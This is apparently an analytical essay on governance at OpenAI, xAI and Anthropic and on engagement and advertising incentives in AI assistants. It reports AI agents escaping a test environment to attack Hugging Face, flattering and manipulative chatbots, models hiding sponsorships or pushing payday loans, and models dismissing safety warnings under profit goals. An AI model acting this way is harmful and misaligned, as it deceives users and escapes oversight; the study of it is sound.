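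The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets OpenAI and the state take disputes to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone. The nonprofit must give the state at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. Berle wanted somebody other than shareholders to be able to enforce any wider duty, and the attorney general can enforce this one. But an attorney general has other priorities and may not want to drive a large employer out of the state. In the same agreement, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California.

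The safety rule also depends on what counts as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the conversion, pointed out in November 2025 that the term includes everything the safety committee decides. Beyond that, the term's limits are unclear. A decision to make a chatbot more flattering could be a safety issue, because flattery might harm vulnerable users, or it could be an ordinary product choice. If the directors treat it as a product choice, they are allowed to consider profit.

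### The first year under the new rules

The committee has used its powers at least a little. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted.

A more serious test came that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their isolated test environment. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, running code on its servers and copying private files. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. After the attack,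 OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

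Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The incident is weak evidence of noncompliance, because the rule governs directors' reasons, not the company's competence, and staff who cared only about safety could also have misjudged the danger. It is better evidence that a committee with the power to halt a release may not learn about a problem that starts months earlier.

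Most of the nonprofit's directors also have a conflict of interest because they sit on the PBC's board. The agreement gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on its board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards. Two of those nine, who joined in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

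### Musk's lawsuit and xAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company and Altman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI replied that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control in 2017. Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

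After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk promised to appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Apparently, no appeal court had ruled by early December.

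The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, 2026). The three-year limit on such claims makes it harder to challenge a gradual change. OpenAI added a for-profit company in 2019, took larger investments from Microsoft over the next four years and dropped the profit caps in 2025. Someone who sues over the first step may not yet have much harm to show, but may miss the deadline by waiting.

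Musk's own AI company, xAI, gave up its legal commitment to the public much faster. By 9 May 2024, 14 months after its founding, it had stopped being a Nevada benefit corporation. It did not announce the change, which CNBC found in state records in 2025. At the time of the change, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Later in May 2024 xAI announced $6 billion in new funding, but there is no public evidence that investors had asked for the change. Nevada's law required little of xAI, so the status may have seemed like unnecessary paperwork. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026.

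### Does the need for money and talent wear these structures down?

Hart and Zingales used "amoral drift" for the way takeovers push listed companies towards profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends the idea to unlisted AI companies. OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders, but it paid employees and Microsoft partly in claims on future profits. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as any shareholder and can halt the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power. The chapter predicts that Anthropic, which has a trust to choose most of its directors, will drift towards profit too.

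Much of the history fits the theory. DeepMind could not leave Google partly because it needed Google's money, and OpenAI loosened its structure each time it needed a lot more capital. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. That conclusion may be too sweeping, because restraint is harder for outsiders to see than a new product. The public learned about OpenAI's two formal delays only because Kolter had to testify. xAI fits the theory less well, since Musk was firmly in charge and no revolt by staff or suppliers forced his decisions.

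The events of 2025 are the best evidence that drift is not inevitable. OpenAI's management wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and investors had made some of their money conditional on a restructuring. Two state officials still got OpenAI to keep that control, and the investors accepted the result, perhaps because they expected the nonprofit to interfere very little. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

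Defenders of the 2025 conditions can argue that they bind OpenAI more firmly than its original charter did. The old board had wider formal powers, since it controlled the whole company and owed investors nothing, but it had never agreed to warn an outside official before giving up those powers. The new conditions are narrower and easier to enforce. On matters other than safety, the PBC's directors may now weigh profit against the mission. Investors' returns are also no longer capped.

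Neither attorney general can make engineers stay, so the conditions do not remove the threat of mass resignation that defeated the board in 2023. They may make it matter less, because few employees would resign over a delay of a few weeks, whereas dismissing a popular chief executive threatened everyone's shares at once. A committee could therefore achieve more by regularly imposing short delays than a board could with one drastic act. Employees would still revolt if the committee tried to stop the company's most important product for a year.

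*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests changing what staff and investors gain when a company drifts from its mission. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, but employees usually gain full ownership of shares within about three years, and some dangers might take much longer to appear. The company could also sell bonds that it has to repay only if it abandons its mission. If it had raised $1 billion this way, abandoning the mission would cost it $1 billion. However, few investors would buy such a bond, because they would lose their money if the company kept to its mission.

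OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. The California agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the nonprofit's Class N shares, which carry the power to choose the PBC's directors. If new investors insisted that the nonprofit give up those shares, nine of the 11 board members deciding would also be directors of the company raising the money.

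## Engagement and advertising in AI assistants, 2025 and 2026

Six months before the attorneys general set their conditions, OpenAI by mistake released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

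Sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, is one way AI assistants could repeat the history of social media. Social media feeds ranked posts by how people reacted, which was often a poor guide to what they wanted. An assistant could go further by writing its own material to get those reactions.

### How training can reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

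OpenAI has not published the weights, but made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business, and the model tries two answers:

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 0.2 | Total if approval counts for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.40 |

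Once the weight on approval passes 0.5, training favours the flattering answer, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

Averages can also hide the problem. In a 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally.

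OpenAI's review did not stop the April update. The usual test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' response. That November, The New York Times reported that people who tried the flattering version were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI promised in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even if user tests looked good.

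ChatGPT had no advertisements in April 2025, so advertising cannot explain the model's flattery. A company that sells subscriptions also wants people to like its product. OpenAI's decision to release the model resembled social media companies' decisions because it trusted users' immediate approval over the doubts of its own staff. OpenAI then withdrew the model quickly, which is less typical of social media, but probably did so because the flattery was so crude that users mocked it. It might have kept a model that was only slightly too agreeable.

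The pressure to keep people coming back also continued. According to the same New York Times report, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

### Experiments on flattery and dependence

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also said they were about 13% more likely to use the chatbot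 again.

This is more worrying than the finding that people like praise, because the same answers that made people worse at handling a quarrel also made them want to return. A company that tracked only return visits would count the flattering chatbot as an improvement. However, the experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they apologised.

Evidence on dependence is weaker. In a 2025 study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them choose how long to chat. People who chatted more were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable by the end. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the study cannot show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

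Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. In about 40% of them, the chatbot tried to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The baseline was low because most people leave after a normal goodbye, but this is the clearest case yet of a chatbot increasing engagement without benefiting the user.

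Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which just over half regularly used AI companions. They predict that entertainment will become a main business for large AI companies, because selling tools for work may not repay the enormous investment. But more than half of OpenAI's revenue still comes from business customers.

### How ChatGPT chooses advertisements

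In May 2024 Sam Altman said at Harvard that advertising combined with AI was "uniquely unsettling", and called it a last resort for OpenAI. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would sell advertisements, and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, uses Altman's remark as an example of how voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient.

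OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the original system. Advertisers submit ads, and software compares them with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. The most relevant ad appears first, labelled and visually separate from the answer. Someone who asks for recipes might see an offer for grocery delivery. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October OpenAI was using a custom language model to work out what a user wanted across several messages and to run auctions among advertisers.

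Only people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, see advertisements. At launch OpenAI excluded anyone it believed to be under 18 and kept advertisements away from topics such as health and politics. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement, but not what anyone wrote. People on the free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day.

OpenAI says that advertisements never influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps this promise, a lender can buy the space near an answer about loans but cannot pay to have ChatGPT recommend a more expensive loan. This protection is stronger than any that a social media feed offers, because a feed has no answer to keep separate from the ads.

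The separation still leaves OpenAI with reasons to shape conversations. Longer conversations have room for more advertisements. Most campaigns now charge by the click or aim for a result such as a purchase, so OpenAI gains more from conversations that lead towards buying something. For example, someone whose bread will not rise may only need a warmer kitchen, but OpenAI earns nothing from an answer that stops there and might earn something from one that goes on to compare bread machines.

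Advertising could influence ChatGPT's answers even if advertisers had no direct control over them. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT and found users equally happy with both, but one produced 5% more clicks on advertisements. Choosing that version would favour advertisers even though each answer remained formally independent. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, and there is no public evidence that it has ever chosen a model this way. But outsiders cannot check which measurements decide a launch, and the GPT-4o episode shows how much those measurements can matter.

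A company can also profit from conversations without putting advertisements next to them. Meta uses what people say to its AI features to personalise advertisements across its other apps.

The separation between advertisements and answers may also become less clear. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, and repeated that advertisements would stay separate from answers. Advertising inside answers would be hard to detect with ordinary tests of ability. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to include advertisements lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

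### How much the advertising is worth

OpenAI's advertising business grew from an annual run rate of $100 million in March to $1 billion by 31 August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $1 billion is equivalent to roughly $83 million a month. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts OpenAI's total run rate in July at $40 billion, so advertising provided about 2.5% of revenue.

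ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so this works out at about $1 a year per user. Meta took in more than $55 in 2025 for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who used its apps daily. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had only just started showing advertisements and did not show them to everyone, but it gives a sense of how far the business could grow.

Advertising provides only 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue, so the company can afford to reject any advertisement that might drive away subscribers. This would be harder if advertising provided 50%. Investors may also want fast growth. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) notes that the company was under pressure to justify its valuation before an expected stock market listing. On this evidence, AI assistants have adopted advertising, as social media did,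 but OpenAI does not yet depend on it.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Other companies build their own assistants on top of these models and can instruct them to promote particular products. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models would respond. Each model played an assistant on a flight-booking site, with instructions that encouraged it to favour certain airlines but did not force it to. It then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time:

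| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When users asked to book a particular flight, many models brought up a sponsored alternative. They did not lie about its price or duration, but on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the best models in the other tests, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

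The most serious result concerned people in financial trouble. Models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted these lenders in at most 1% of cases, while all the other leading models did so in at least 60%.

A separate system selects ChatGPT's advertisements, so these results apply to what could happen if a company dropped that separation, or if a travel site never had it. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. In another test, Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A company that wants an honest assistant therefore has to test the model it uses and cannot rely on such an instruction.

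Users can also reduce sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on 12 models, ten of them with openly available weights. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time without this request and 1% of the time with it. This works well for users who already suspect a bias. Someone desperate for cash is less likely to ask, and the ten models mentioned payday lenders or their loans to such users 96% of the time.

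### What a limit on advertising might do

Regulators could limit how much advertising an assistant carries, but the company could respond by changing its service and prices. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, built a mathematical model of this in October. A single company designs a range of plans and chooses the quality, the amount of advertising and the price of each. What a user gains from a plan is

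θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

where θ is how much the user values quality, q is the quality of the service, α is the amount of advertising from 0 to 1, δ is the share of usefulness that full advertising destroys, and T is the price.

Advertising makes answers less useful, perhaps because users trust them less or tell the assistant less about themselves. But the company earns more from advertisements when the service is better, which gives it a reason to improve plans for people who would pay little. Without advertising, half the potential users in the model get no useful service.

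People who pay to avoid advertisements can also lose out. If the cheaper plans are full of advertising, they are a poor alternative, so the company can charge more for the same ad-free plan.

In one example, full advertising destroys 90% of the service's usefulness. Ji and colleagues calculated the total benefit to users under three rules:

| Rule | Total benefit to users | Compared with no limit |
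|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0316 | |
| At most 78% of full advertising | 0.0490 | 55% higher |
| Complete ban | 0.0417 | 32% higher |

The moderate limit does best because users keep 30% of the usefulness instead of 10%, while advertising still pays for some of the quality. The result depends heavily on how harmful advertising is. In versions of the model where some people get no useful service even with advertising, a slightly tighter limit makes users worse off overall, because more people lose the service.

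Nobody has measured δ for a real assistant. A labelled advertisement near an answer surely destroys much less than 90% of the answer's usefulness, so the example is a weak argument for limiting ChatGPT's current advertisements. It would be more relevant to advertising that changed the answers. The model also leaves out competition between companies and assumes that users can judge what a service is worth to them, which is a poor assumption for children. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2026 would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

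### Telling a model to maximise profit

An assistant may also neglect other people because its owner tells it to make money. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, the MIT researcher So (2026) had eight models review documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained a possible warning sign and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the threshold for reporting to the board.

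In some trials, the instructions also said that the model's main objective was to maximise profitability. The instructions warned equally against raising trivial matters and missing serious ones. Over 3,600 trials, the profit instruction raised the share of warnings that models dismissed by 6.8 percentage points and reduced the share they recommended taking to the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Models nearly always acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning, but with the profit instruction they more often gave a financial reason to dismiss it.

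The average hides large differences. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed about 21 percentage points more warnings, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba barely changed.

A follow-up with four models tested other objectives, without the warning about trivial matters:

| Objective in the instructions | Change in warnings dismissed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | +9.7 |
| Growth | +9.7 |
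| Profit | +8.3 |
| Serving stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit and safety | +6.4 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The changes for stakeholders and for profit combined with safety narrowly missed statistical significance. But they were almost as large as the change for profit, so it is hard to blame profit alone. Almost any business goal seems to make these models less cautious. A benefit corporation that told its AI to serve all stakeholders might therefore have much the same problem.

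The results apply only to borderline cases, because every model reported obvious dangers whatever its instructions. Because So chose documents on which a competent reviewer could reasonably decide either way, nobody can say how many of the extra dismissals were mistakes. Real companies also have other staff who might notice a problem. In a small preliminary test, letting o4-mini reason for longer cut the effect from about 20 points to 3, so newer models that reason more may be less susceptible.

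A worker on the factory floor would take little comfort from the objection that the models simply did what they were told. A human manager with the same instruction might also play down a warning, but a manager can be afraid of getting hurt or going to prison. A company can also run the same model in a thousand offices at once.

### Who pays for free access

The best defence of advertising is that most people will not or cannot pay for an assistant. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, so about one user in 18 was paying. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that advertisements support free and low-cost access. Advertising also paid for free web search.

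For now, though, advertising covers only a small part of the cost. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's computing costs in 2025 at more than $9 billion, about nine times the advertising run rate of August 2026. Subscribers, business customers and investors have paid for most of the free service. The defence therefore applies mainly to the future, when investors may be less willing to fund the service. It would be stronger if OpenAI published how much advertising had improved the free plan.

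Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements, a few days before they appeared in ChatGPT. It argued that even advertisements separate from the answers would give a company an incentive to maximise the time people spend with its assistant. Altman replied that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. Claude also has a free version, with usage limits.

Subscriptions give a company a different incentive from advertising. Suppose a conversation costs the company 5 cents in computing. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves it with $15 after 100 conversations but only $5 after 300, so the company would prefer to solve the user's problem quickly, as long as the user renews. If advertisements bring in 8 cents a conversation, the company gains 3 cents every time an ad-supported user comes back.

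However, people may renew their subscriptions out of attachment. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Companion apps also make it hard for users to say goodbye, even though they commonly sell subscriptions.

A company that depends on subscriptions also has little reason to serve people who cannot pay. In the earlier example, it would skip a Project B that brought poor users 30 and the company 2, unless someone else covered the cost. Advertisers could cover it, but so could business customers or a government.

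Business customers raise a different problem because they often use AI on other people. When an insurer buys an assistant to handle claims, the insurer is the customer, not the person making the claim. The insurer writes the instructions and may want fewer payouts. Abiri notes that Anthropic's published principles for Claude generally rank instructions from such businesses above those of users, and do not cover some models for specialised uses, including military ones.

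Large customers can also pressure the company itself. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation that normally applies to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued and kept to its limits despite the designation, but its executives had chosen those limits and written them into a contract. Its pledge about advertising is easier to drop because no customer or regulator has to agree, and Anthropic has said only that it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind.

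## Anthropic's trust and its 2026 stock market listing

Future executives at Anthropic could drop the limits the company defended against the Defense Department. Its main safeguard against this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who elect part of the board. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and its stated public benefit is the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Shareholders normally elect a PBC's directors, but the founders wanted some directors to answer to people with no money in the company.

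### How the trust works

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. It is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim rather than to enrich named people, and its aim is the same as the company's. It has places for five trustees, who jointly control Class T, a special class of stock that pays no dividends but carries the right to elect directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic promised this would grow to a majority within about four years. In September 2026, Anthropic merged the original 1,000 Class T shares into one.

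The founders helped choose the first trustees. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees have since chosen their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). None of the four is an AI safety researcher by profession. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was, but he left in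 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

Trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic shares directly. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though a trustee could still own a little of the company through an index fund.

### Counting the seats

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus as first filed, the company says that the directors elected through Class T will make up a majority of the board. This is true, but it leaves out a complication that Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains:

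| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates someone, but a committee of the board must consent |

The founders will probably control that committee. Removing the seventh director also requires the committee's consent, so the trust cannot replace that director on its own.

Imagine that the board has to decide whether to hold back a profitable model, and that the founders want to release it while the trust wants to wait. If the directors vote with whoever elected them, the result depends on the seventh seat:

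| Seventh director | Votes to wait | Votes to release |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trust | 4 | 3 |
| Agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 |
| Nobody in the seat | 3 | 3 |

A seat on the board could realistically stay empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), described the board as it stood on 7 October, when the trust could still fill four seats without anyone's consent. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and it had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break most ties. The trust had therefore lacked a working majority for about five months because it had left its own seat empty. If the new charter keeps the same rule on ties, the founders could win a close vote by refusing every nominee for the seventh seat.

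Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts any "controlled company", meaning one where a single holder can elect most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's majority, and that the company is using it to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust's formal power therefore helps a founder to sit on the committee that can veto the trust's choice.

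A reasonable argument for the veto is that without it, three of the five trustees might be able to replace most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The founders cannot choose the seventh director alone either, so they too need someone the other side can accept. Directors also use their own judgment. Those the trust has elected include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and neither is likely to take orders from a trustee. But their independence also limits the trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley whom Ortutay quotes, points out that it "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors". If the trust disagrees with them, it has to make the effort to remove them, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

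### The founders' share

The founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single Class F share, which pays them nothing and belongs to a company the seven founders own together. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never have more than 49.9% of the total vote, however many Anthropic issues. Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders had no extra votes before the listing and wanted them partly as insulation from outside shareholders.

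Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% in favour and 40% against, the Class F votes are split the same way, so the public in effect decides. When the founders do agree, the public's vote only signals its opinion.

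Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, if only three stayed, two of them could apparently agree to direct a majority of the votes at one of the world's most valuable companies. Ordinary founders' shares, like those at Google and Meta, usually lose power as their owners sell them, but a founder of Anthropic can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote.

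After Class F disappears, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Someone who bought most of the Class A shares could then replace only some of the directors in any one year. KSL notes that companies once commonly used such boards to resist hostile takeovers, but that large American companies have mostly abandoned them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic's status as a PBC would also matter most in a takeover after Class F disappears, because no bidder can win without the founders while they hold half the votes.

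The trust has no end date, so it would become the strongest power in the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust is not ready for this. He writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

### Who can overrule the trust

In the first version of the trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, so critics suspected that investors could abolish the trust whenever it became inconvenient.

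The agreement became public only with the 2026 prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees other than the founders receive another special class of shares, Class E, which pays nothing and carries votes on only a few matters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a competitor loses these shares.

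This gives employees a formal role in addition to the informal one they already had. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees could use votes instead. People who build the technology may judge its dangers better than a pension fund would, and many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission. But many also own ordinary shares. If the trust blocked a release that would have raised the share price, the employees who might help overrule it would lose money.

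The arrangement is still hard to change. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, studied it for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which notes that any change needs substantial agreement from several parties. Even if somebody outside the trust obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's rules on public benefit.

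### The offering and the pledges

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million Class A shares at $83, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million of these, and the company sold the rest. Trading began the next day. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the banks running it had bought another 147 million shares under an option. The public offering therefore came to about $93.5 billion.

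Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Zinner says Anthropic keeps about $117 billion from both sales after fees. All seven companies received Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A but almost no votes. Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, also hold Class N shares.

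Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and has contributed 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A founder owns about 240 million shares, so at $83 a share, each would give away roughly $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

These sums could do an enormous amount of good by paying for many projects that no company would fund, like Project B in the earlier example. They are less useful for preventing harm. If a risky release made Anthropic $100 billion more valuable and cost outsiders $20 billion, the fund's shares would gain only about $5 billion, and the fund might spend that money on people other than those harmed.

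The pledges also change the founders' motives less than they seem to. A founder who keeps $4 billion in shares loses $400 million when the share price falls 10%. A founder who cares only about charity may still want a higher price, because it would make the donation larger. The trustees are the only people in the structure who are supposed to have almost no stake in the price.

Anthropic tells investors that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, any of which could cost shareholders money. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's PBC status might lead some investors to discount the shares. If they did, the discount was small enough for Anthropic to complete a record offering. One explanation, from Mowshowitz, is that the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and how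 much Anthropic would give up for safety. He also interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do.

### Protection from shareholders, and from everyone else

Supporters think the structure lets Anthropic make slow or costly decisions without fear of the stock market. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. Bernstein found that inventiveness fell less at newly listed companies whose chief executives were harder to dismiss, which gives this view some support. Unlike ordinary dual-class shares, the structure also gives someone besides the founders a say.

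Anthropic also faces pressure from its spending commitments and its suppliers. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on computing, and Zinner reports that about $71 billion of this falls due within twelve months of September 2026. With bills this large, Anthropic needs to grow fast, whoever elects its directors. Some of its suppliers also lend it money. Broadcom agreed to cover up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent with loans at 9% interest, rising to 13% in what the contract calls a breach period, and Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Zinner finds no evidence that suppliers have used such rights to influence the company.

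Critics worry more about how the founders and trustees might use their freedom. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and says the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Donations may not disperse the founders' power much, since two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei their votes.

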